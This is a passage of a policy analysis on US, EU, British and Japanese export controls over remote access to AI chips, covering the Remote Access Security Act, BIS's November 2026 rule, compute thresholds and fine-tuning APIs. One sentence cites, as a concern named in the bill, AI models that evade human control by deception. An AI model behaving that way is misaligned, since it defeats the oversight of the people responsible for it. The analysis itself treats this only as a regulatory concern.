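Passing on a password can count as an export. In 2016 BIS added a rule to help companies keep controlled files in the cloud. Under this rule, sending unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it is encrypted end to end to a set standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in a Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). But under section 734.19 of the EAR, anyone who would need a licence to send the technology also needs one to pass on a key or password that they know will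 release it.

The legal effect of sharing a login therefore depends on what it gives access to. Sharing a password can require a licence if the server holds controlled chip drawings. If the server has eight powerful chips but stores no data, sharing the password releases no technology, so section 734.19 does not apply, even though this access may be worth far more to an AI developer than the drawings.

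Weapons were another exception from the start. In the 2009 opinion, BIS reminded providers that US persons need a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This restriction covers services, so it applies to cloud computing although the rest of the EAR does not. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the service will give such assistance. BIS also said that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider that cannot see the customer's application will seldom know that it supports weapons work.

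BIS (2025) applied the same kind of control to AI in a policy statement of 13 May 2025. It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in D:5 countries or Macau. The statement lists three activities that may need a licence when someone knows that the model will serve such an end:

- selling or sending chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of those places;
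- transferring chips that a provider already has to a new user or use, with the same knowledge;
- giving support or performing a service as a US person, knowing that it may assist such training.

The second item comes closest to regulating the rental, since the chips can stay in the same rack while their use changes. Still, none of the three treats the customer's login as an export. They instead regulate the seller of the chips, the provider and any American who helps.

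The licence requirement also doesn't cover most leases, because it applies only when the landlord knows of a weapons or intelligence use. A landlord who accepts INF Tech's denial of military research, and sees no sign to the contrary, doesn't have that knowledge, however many chips it leases. BIS tried to narrow this gap by forbidding companies to "self-blind" and by publishing warning signs to look for. It also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supporting such training even when they had broken no rule. That threat probably matters more than the licence requirement to a data centre that depends on Nvidia.

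### The European Union, Britain and Japan

Other governments also build their rules around sending software or technology, although their wording is sometimes broader. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation counts electronic transmission of software or technology outside the EU as an export, and this includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people there. A company that lets a customer outside the EU download controlled software from a server in Frankfurt is therefore exporting it. It is less clear whether the company makes the software available to a customer who only runs it on the server.

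The EU regulation also controls technical assistance, which it defines to include "any other technical service" and help given by electronic means. A regulator might try to treat chip rental as technical assistance. Even then, the control applies only when the assistance relates to listed items and those items may serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes, so it would not cover an ordinary training job.

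When Britain left the EU, it kept an older EU regulation with nearly the same wording on electronic transmission. Its Export Control Order 2008 separately defines electronic transfer as the transmission of software or technology, and restricts technical assistance that the provider knows to be for weapons of mass destruction. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission for transactions that provide technology for designing, making or using listed goods, and Japan counts programs and technical assistance as technology. Because the Act applies to providing technology, it could be read to cover hosted use of a listed program without a download.

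Remotely using only a chip's computing power fits none of these definitions well, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives neither the provider's software nor its know-how.

### Four versions of one bill

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over this kind of use. Congress has considered four versions. The House passed the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler of New York reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which had the broadest definition of the four. In December, four senators from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a revised version of Lawler's text,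 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*.

| Version | Whose access | Items | Risk test | Functions named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, passed September 2024 | Any foreign person | Those on the Commerce Control List | Use of the functions "may pose a serious risk" | Training certain AI models; using quantum computers; using hacking tools |
| House, introduced April 2025 | Any foreign person | All under US jurisdiction | None | None |
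| Senate, introduced December 2025 | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Those on the Commerce Control List, through rented infrastructure | Commerce Secretary determines that use "has demonstrated a serious risk" | Training certain AI models; using tools for cyberattack; abusive surveillance |
| House, passed January 2026 | Any foreign person | All under US jurisdiction | Commerce Secretary determines that use "could pose a serious risk" | None |

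The Commerce Control List sets out, by technical specification, the items BIS considers sensitive. US jurisdiction extends much further. As Latham & Watkins explain, it covers everything located in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere, and certain foreign products made with American parts or technology. A US statute could therefore apply to a server in Jakarta, and the House text could apply to ordinary software.

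The bill that the House passed names no country and no function, though people sometimes describe it as listing dangerous uses. The floor debate may have encouraged this. The Congressional Record (2026) shows four members speaking, all in favour. One of them, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and gave surveillance, dangerous AI models and cyberattack tools as examples. Those countries and functions are in the Senate bill.

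The lists in the other versions are only examples, introduced by "such as". They include AI models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or acquire, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control by deception. The Senate bill adds surveillance that mainly serves to undermine human rights, including through spyware and biometric identification. Target detection, the military function in Kim's example of an API endpoint, is on neither list. A general-purpose language model such as DeepSeek-V3 would not obviously qualify either, though most supporters of the bill want to stop the renting of chips to train one.

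### A category beside "export"

Lawler's bill leaves the statutory meaning of "export" unchanged. It adds a definition of remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, and inserts the term after "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" in many provisions. In a few places it replaces "export controls" with "controls", since the law would no longer deal only with exports.

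Creating a separate category was sensible because declaring a login to be an export would have changed every rule that depends on the word "export", including the rules on deemed exports, encrypted storage and who counts as an exporter. With a separate category, BIS could still hold that a hosted program stays where it is, and require a licence to use it.

The bill would restrict remote access only once BIS had written regulations specifying which items, users and uses need a licence. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed as it wrote them. Latham & Watkins point out that the regulations could cover far more than AI chips, or apply to only a few users and uses.

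### The test of serious risk

Under the House definition, network access to an item counts as remote access only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the item's use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill sets no threshold of computing power, lists no factors to weigh, and does not require evidence that a particular customer is dangerous. Because "could" requires only a possible risk, the standard is easy to meet for a chip that can train almost any model, and probably for much other equipment too.

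The Senate's "has demonstrated" wording is stricter. Read literally, it would require the Secretary to point to a risk that had already appeared through the use of software, which is awkward for a law against future weapons. A court might accept evidence from similar cases, but a cloud company could use the wording to argue against that. The 2024 test had a different weakness, which was that its definition did not say who decides whether a use is risky, so a provider might have had to guess.

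The House text also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", although it keeps the existing standard of intent for crimes. The bill applies to providing access as well as gaining it, so a provider that failed to notice a customer's Chinese parent company could be liable once BIS had written its rules.

### Which interfaces the bill would cover

The choice of text would matter for the turbine company. The Senate bill covers only "infrastructure as a service", so it would apply to the company's SSH session but probably not to its console login to a managed cluster.

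No version of the bill in Congress mentions machine learning as a service. The phrase comes from an amendment that IAPS proposed to the Senate bill. The amendment would add managed platforms, including any service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The law would then cover the managed cluster and the fine-tuning API, so a developer could no longer avoid it just by choosing a more convenient product.

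The word "operate" might extend the amendment to query-only APIs, since someone who sends questions to a hosted model is, in a loose sense, operating it. IAPS seems not to intend this, since it discusses finished software services separately. But it reads the House text as already covering such services, and warns Congress to set limits if it wants to give BIS power over access to AI models. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, likewise lists hosted software and rented infrastructure as services that BIS could regulate.

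The 2026 House text also drops the 2024 bill's reference to an item's "functions" and lets the Secretary decide which uses matter.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters mostly argue that the rules should treat renting and buying alike. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Senator Dave McCormick (2025), a sponsor of the Senate bill, gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips. The advocacy group FDD Action made the same case in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders urging them to prioritise the bill (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026).

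The slogan is not quite accurate, because a government can cut off a renter but not an owner. It may therefore reasonably allow some rentals of chips that it would never allow anyone to buy, even though it cannot recall weights already downloaded. The House bill would allow this, since BIS could license rentals on easier terms than sales.

The size of the problem is also in dispute. IAPS cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would raise its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. The leases named in public are far smaller. The roughly 60,000 Blackwell chips in the reported and planned deals of INF Tech, ByteDance and Datasection's customer equal about 135,000 H100s in training speed. Megaspeed's data centres, unreported leases and large American clouds would have to supply the rest. The higher estimate may be right, but it depends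 on contracts that outsiders have not seen.

Another argument concerns BIS's legal authority. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on chips remotely. Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, argued that the law did not explicitly cover remote access, and that President Trump had removed the safeguards in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing them. A statute would give BIS a firmer legal basis than a policy statement. But McCormick slightly overstated the problem, because BIS could already require a licence for knowing support of weapons and military intelligence.

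Critics worry most that the bill is too broad. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a law-firm commentary, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has assumed that selling computing power is not an export. IAPS supports the bill but sees a danger in giving the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The Senate sponsors seem to have taken such complaints seriously, since their bill ends the new powers after ten years and requires a report on how to protect privacy and keep compliance costs down.

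The objection about breadth is stronger. Companies can change their procedures, and most large providers already check customers against sanctions lists. It is harder to justify a power over every foreign user of every American item, limited mainly by one official's view of what could be risky, when nearly all the sponsors' examples involve AI chips. Together, the Senate's country list and the IAPS amendment would deal with most of those examples and burden everyone else much less.

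The Cloud Security Act, a smaller proposal that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, does not involve licences. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). That could help a provider that has noticed something suspicious but fears legal trouble for disclosing it. It would do little if the provider cannot see its customer's code or does not want to lose a customer worth a billion dollars.

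### The bill in December 2026

The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law in early December 2026. The Senate version had been in the Senate Banking Committee for a year. In June, Lawler had proposed adding the House text to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), published by the House Rules Committee. Sponsors often attach stalled measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year.

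An article on Senator Jim Banks' website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), reported in July that Senate leaders planned to attach three other chip bills to the NDAA: the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China; the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips abroad. Lawler's bill was not among them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that new criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, from both parties had pushed lawmakers to back the package.

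By then BIS had issued its own rule on remote access to AI chips, on 16 November, without waiting for Congress. The House committee on China welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

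## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. A company that supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The administration had been working on such a rule since at least August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, so it applied at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

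The 132-page document also tightens the rules for foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, and it formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removes the control category for model weights. A company that rents chips to a Chinese developer may therefore need a licence for the chips, but no category specifically covers the weights the developer takes away. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for ordinary AI because of an executive order.

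### A licence for the chips

The control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, applies when a company exports, reexports or transfers chips and knows they will serve a data centre, "wherever located", that gives significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another Group D:5 country. The licence is for the chips. Logging in still isn't an export, and the customer doesn't have to apply for anything.

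If the parties to INF Tech's lease in Jakarta made the same deal today, Aivres would need a licence before shipping the racks to Indosat, because it reportedly brought in INF Tech as the tenant and so would know the intended use. If Indosat had instead bought the racks for Indonesian banks and leased them to INF Tech a year later, Indosat would need the licence, because BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay where they are. The same applies to an owner that had no part in the original sale, such as one that bought the servers second-hand.

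BIS's May 2025 policy statement had already tied licence requirements to the use of chips for training, but only where someone knew that the model would serve weapons or military intelligence. The new rule drops that condition, so INF Tech's denial of military research no longer matters. A company renting out chips now has to know only who the customer is and how much computing power it rents, which the rental contract normally states.

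In January 2026, BIS had begun to consider licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. One condition was that the Chinese buyer check its own customers well enough to prevent unauthorised remote access. That condition concerned outsiders using chips in China, whereas the November rule concerns Chinese companies using chips elsewhere.

Much of the 2009 opinion still applies. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for remote computing but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese company can still rent fifty chips abroad without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

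The control does not seem to cover chips inside the United States, because moving a server from California to Ohio is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Despite the words "wherever located", a Chinese company could apparently still rent a large cluster in Ohio. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the target as "overseas data centers". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly narrows this to data centres in embargoed countries. The rentals that worried US officials were in places like Malaysia, which is not embargoed.

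The rule keeps foreign-made chips that depend on American technology under US jurisdiction worldwide, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. The EAR usually doesn't cover foreign products if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. Morrison Foerster points out that this exception isn't available here, so a data centre can't avoid the rule by buying the chips inside a foreign-built server.

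### Which customers count

A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent company, are in China. The Malaysian firm in the suitcase case would count if someone traced its ownership back to China. The rule also covers "indirect" access, which should include deals like Datasection's, where the customer reportedly acts through a third party.

However, a Chinese developer that set up a genuine head office and parent company in Singapore might fall outside the licence requirement, even if all its engineers stayed in Shanghai. BIS would probably be suspicious of such a move, because it tells data centres and exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. But the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, and a company with Chinese owners can have its headquarters elsewhere.

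### Twelve million units of TPP

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,830. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast, and the TPP comes out the same. The limit in H100s is:

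12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 and H200 | about 15,830 | about 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

Four of INF Tech's 32 racks would stay within the limit, but a fifth rack would exceed it. The whole lease is about seven times the limit, and ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster is over a hundred times the limit.

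TPP measures capacity at one moment, so the rule doesn't add up use over time. If 758 H100s run for a year at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they perform:

758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

A Chinese developer could do all of this without its chip provider needing a licence. The provider would need one if the developer rented 10,000 H100s for a single day, although those chips would perform only about a twenty-eighth as many operations. The six-month user in Kim's example, with 100 H100s, has about 13 per cent of the permitted capacity, so it would never reach the limit however long the lease ran.

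With computing power just under the limit, the final training run of Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3 would take about four months, and Qwen2.5-72B's would take about ten. Llama 3.1 405B would need four years, and Grok 4 would need more than fifty. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic could go nearly twice as fast, because TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

BIS writes that the rule prevents use at a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". This is about right for training the largest models, but not for running them, which takes far fewer than 758 chips, or for training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The limit probably does more to slow research, because a developer needs many trial runs before the final one, and when a full-sized run takes four months, there is little time to repeat failed ones.

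### Linked data centres and shared customers

The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one customer between two of them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company exceed the limit. They would not if they were unconnected and had different owners, so a customer could in principle divide its work among sites with several owners.

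It is less clear whether the Chinese customers of one data centre are counted together. BIS's explanation refers in one place to power provided to "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups rent 100 H100s each, each is far below the limit, but their combined 1,000 chips exceed it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for public comment.

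The wording could also affect the operator's other customers. The test is whether chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company too much power, and who will use those particular chips may not matter. Once a site is over the limit, a new server for a German bank might need a licence too. This may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

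### Whether queries to a hosted model count

A Chinese company can also use chips without renting any, by sending questions to a model that another company runs. BIS does not say in its summary of the rule whether this gives the company "direct or indirect access" to computing power.

The rule arguably covers API access. "Indirect" is a broad word, and the rule applies to computing power provided "to or for" a company. BIS also lists both training and running models among the uses it wants to prevent. A company that sends millions of queries uses someone else's chips for its own benefit, much like a company that rents them.

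The narrower reading seems more natural. The customer of a query-only API receives answers but can't choose what the chips do, so the company running the model has the computing power. TPP is also a poor measure for queries, because thousands of customers may use the same chips within a second. An API provider would have to estimate each customer's share, whereas a company that rents out chips can count the chips in each lease.

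Few customers would reach the limit even if queries counted towards it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, with about two operations per weight, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. Chips that answer queries often run well below their maximum speed. At 10 per cent of maximum speed, 758 H100s would produce about a million tokens a second, or 88 billion a day.

The rule is clearer when a Chinese developer rents chips abroad to run its own model for users there. The developer itself then has the computing power, so the company renting out the chips needs a licence if that power exceeds the limit.

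### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop. BIS exempted them because it says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". TikTok's owner, ByteDance, clearly benefits from the exemption.

The control here depends on what the chips are doing, which is much harder to check than who the customer is and how many chips it has, the tests used everywhere else. Chips that train a recommender can train a language model the next day. If the customer switches, the landlord needs a licence, but a landlord that can't see its customer's code may not find out. It could ask for a written promise, or watch for changes in power draw and network traffic. Recommenders tend to use memory differently from language models,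 so monitoring might work for honest customers, but a customer that wanted to hide a training run could mix the two workloads.

The exemption also seems inconsistent with BIS's list of dangers, which includes "weaponized disinformation", because recommender systems determine which posts people see. BIS may have judged that ByteDance can run its recommender on older chips anyway, or that cutting off a popular app's servers would do more harm than good.

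### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The penalty is indirect because continuing an old lease doesn't involve moving the chips or changing their use, but BIS can refuse the data centre the next generation of chips. An operator that plans to keep growing therefore has more to lose than one that already has all the hardware it wants.

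The ninety days before the deadline are also long enough for INF Tech to complete a larger training run than DeepSeek-V3's on its leased chips and download the weights.

BIS's view of older deals is in dispute. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies had used remotely. BIS's argument may rest on its description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", under which exporters already needed a licence to send chips abroad "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If a chip bought to fulfil a Chinese tenant's lease was "for" that tenant, some past deals may have been unlawful even before the new rule.

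It would be hard to show that the earlier law already required a licence for every large lease to a Chinese company. Wiley says that law did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where the chips could not be sent. BIS's conduct supports Wiley's reading. If all those leases had already required a licence, BIS would hardly have needed its narrower May 2025 statement about weapons and intelligence, or the new rule.

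### Five countries that now need licences

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chinese companies have been renting or planning to rent in the four Asian countries, but none of the leases described above was in Brazil.

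Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones such as Indosat. Section 744.24 still applies to the American companies, so they need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from their foreign sites.

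| Deal | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian company imports 2,304 Blackwell chips for INF Tech | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesian company imports the same chips for local banks | No | Yes |
| American cloud company ships 5,000 B200s to its own Malaysian site for Western customers | No | No, with reports |
| Japanese company imports 5,000 B200s to Sydney for a Chinese-owned customer | Yes | No |
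| German company rents 300 B200s in Frankfurt to a Shanghai developer | No | No |

BIS will consider applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Its text allows the government to approve most applications or almost none.

### Legal authority and authorship

Senator McCormick had argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote training. The rule avoids most of this objection by regulating the chips, over which BIS clearly has authority. The rule is weakest where a data centre signs a lease for computing power after the chips are delivered. The data centre could argue that it remains the chips' user regardless of who its tenants are, and that selling computing power was always the intended use. BIS would answer that the use includes who receives the computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would settle this dispute by giving BIS explicit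 authority over remote access itself.

No court challenge appears to have been reported by early December, and one would be difficult. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment. The same statute rules out most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency over export controls, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

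The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, but doesn't explain why. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still issued the rule under its own authority, so who wrote it probably matters more politically than legally. The officials who must enforce the rule may not enforce it very hard if they didn't want it.

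### Enforcement and reactions

The Commerce Department was under pressure when it issued the rule. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. House Democrats still asked for records on the Singapore chip investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

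John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the B200, but ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in the summer. Each company received about thirteen times as much computing power as it could rent from a foreign data centre without the provider needing a licence.

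BIS cannot inspect every data centre in South-East Asia, so it relies on operators to investigate their customers and on governments to cooperate. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export control system. It can also put companies on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed listing Megaspeed for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the list on 23 November, a week after issuing the rule.

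Rhodium estimates that if the United States firmly enforced its controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be twelve times the total available to Chinese companies, instead of six times. The estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't show how much the remote-access rule would contribute. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from five to seventeen, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself.

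Rhodium also considers a more conciliatory policy, in which Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The ratio would then fall to between three and five by 2030. The case-by-case licences would allow this policy and let Washington see who was renting and cut them off later. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

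## Training and fine-tuning sold as API calls

The November rule counts chips, which works when a customer leases a known number of them. Some companies now sell training without giving the customer chips or a login to a machine, which leaves nothing as easy to count. A program on the customer's own computer sends training examples over the internet, and the provider charges by the amount of text it processes.

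The main example is Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company. Tinker gives users less control than an SSH session, because they have no direct access to the operating system or the chips. It gives them much more control than the fine-tuning endpoint in the turbine example, where the provider chooses the training method and usually keeps the weights.

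### Tinker's four basic calls

The customer writes a short program that runs on a computer without any AI chips, and Thinking Machines turns its requests into work for many chips at once. The overview in the documentation, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, lists four main functions. The turbine company's engineer would choose a base model by name and then use them like this:

- `forward_backward` sends a batch of examples, perhaps sixteen repair questions with good answers. The provider's chips run the model on the batch, measure how far its predictions are from the good answers, and compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the error. The weights stay as they are for now.
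- `optim_step` uses the gradient to adjust the weights. These two calls together make one training step, and the program repeats them with new batches.
- `sample` sends the model a question and returns its answer, so the engineer can check whether it is improving.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint from which training can resume.

The same calls also support reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. The engineer's program asks the model for several answers to each question, scores them on the customer's side, and sends them back with instructions to make the better ones more likely. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference page for these functions, also describes custom error measures that run on the customer's computer. Thinking Machines therefore receives the training text, which the owner of a rented server normally doesn't see, but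 may not know how the customer judged the answers.

Thinking Machines manages the hardware for Tinker. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), its review of the first year, reports that the company moved the service to newer chips twice without any downtime. Tinker customers don't need to know which chips they are using or how many, whereas a customer leasing a cluster would know both because it would be paying for them.

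### Models, prices and downloads

Tinker offers about two dozen models with published weights, including Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' own Inkling. Many are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists sizes from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. The larger models use only some of their weights for each token, which keeps the price down.

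Suppose the turbine company has 5,000 questions and answers averaging 1,000 tokens each, and trains on all of them three times. That makes 15 million tokens.

| Base model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training price per million tokens | Cost of the turbine job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | $0.74 | $11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $11 |
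| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 | $23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $6.60 | $99 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $480 |

These are the costs of one successful run. Adapting one of the largest open models costs less than a business flight, but preparing the data would probably cost the company far more, and it would want to try several settings. Reinforcement learning is also more expensive because the model has to write its answers before anyone can score them. Thinking Machines charges $25 per million tokens for text generated by Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

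Tinker's customers can download any checkpoint they have saved, including in a standard format for use with other providers. They can therefore keep what they train, as the Chinese company that rented servers in Malaysia did, but without having to fly anyone to a data centre.

### Low-rank adaptation

Tinker can charge so little partly because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large tables of weights. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

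new matrix = W + B × A

If W has m rows and n columns, it contains m × n weights. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so together they contain only r × (m + n) weights. Training adjusts only B and A. The number r is the rank, and a low rank limits how complicated the change to W can be.

Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models on Tinker, has 36 layers with seven such matrices in each. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* uses a rank of 32 in its sample code, which gives the following count for one layer:

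| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Weights in the original | Weights in the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million | 524,288 |
| Key and value (2) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million | 327,680 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 4,096 × 12,288 | 151.0 million | 1,572,864 |
| Total | | 192.9 million | 2,424,832 |

The add-on has 87.3 million weights across 36 layers, about 1.1 per cent of the model's 8.2 billion. At two bytes per weight, it makes a 175-megabyte file that downloads in about a second and a half over a one-gigabit connection.

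LoRA cuts the arithmetic by only roughly a third, because the chips can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights, but every example still has to pass through the whole model and the error signal has to travel back through it. LoRA saves far more memory. Full training with a common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 130 gigabytes for this model, before counting the space for the examples. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 gigabytes and everything for the add-on takes about 1.4, so the job fits comfortably on one good chip. Several customers can also share one copy of the frozen model, each with their own add-on, which makes it practical to sell training in small portions.

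Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for narrow tasks, where the model mostly needs to learn which of its existing abilities to apply. LoRA trains a small add-on to the model, which has less room for a large body of new knowledge. It also doesn't help anyone train a new model from scratch, because it needs a good existing model to add to. Tinker offers only LoRA, not full fine-tuning.

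### Fine-tuning services that keep the weights

OpenAI sells fine-tuning on quite different terms. In its basic service, documented in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, one request starts the job and the weights stay with OpenAI, as with the fine-tuning endpoint in the turbine example. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version for reasoning models, in which the customer supplies questions and a grader that scores each answer. OpenAI's platform generates the answers and updates the model, which the customer then uses through OpenAI's ordinary API.

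OpenAI also checked who was using the second service. A user's post, *openai now has an rl api which is broadly accessible*, reports that someone on the account had to upload photos of their ID and face. At that time the service covered only one model, o4-mini.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform to self-serve customers. In May 2026, it blocked new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it extended the block to those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will extend it to all remaining customers. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

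A tuned model may not stay available for long. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 and its smaller version on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. If the turbine company tuned GPT-4.1 at the start of that month, it would have its model for less than two weeks unless it could arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing time had been wasted.

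Thinking Machines also retires models, and in June 2026 it dropped more than a dozen, including most of the Llama and older Qwen models. But a customer who had downloaded an add-on could combine it with the published base model and keep running it elsewhere. The OpenAI customer's capability is dependent in the strict sense, because OpenAI can end it by retiring the model.

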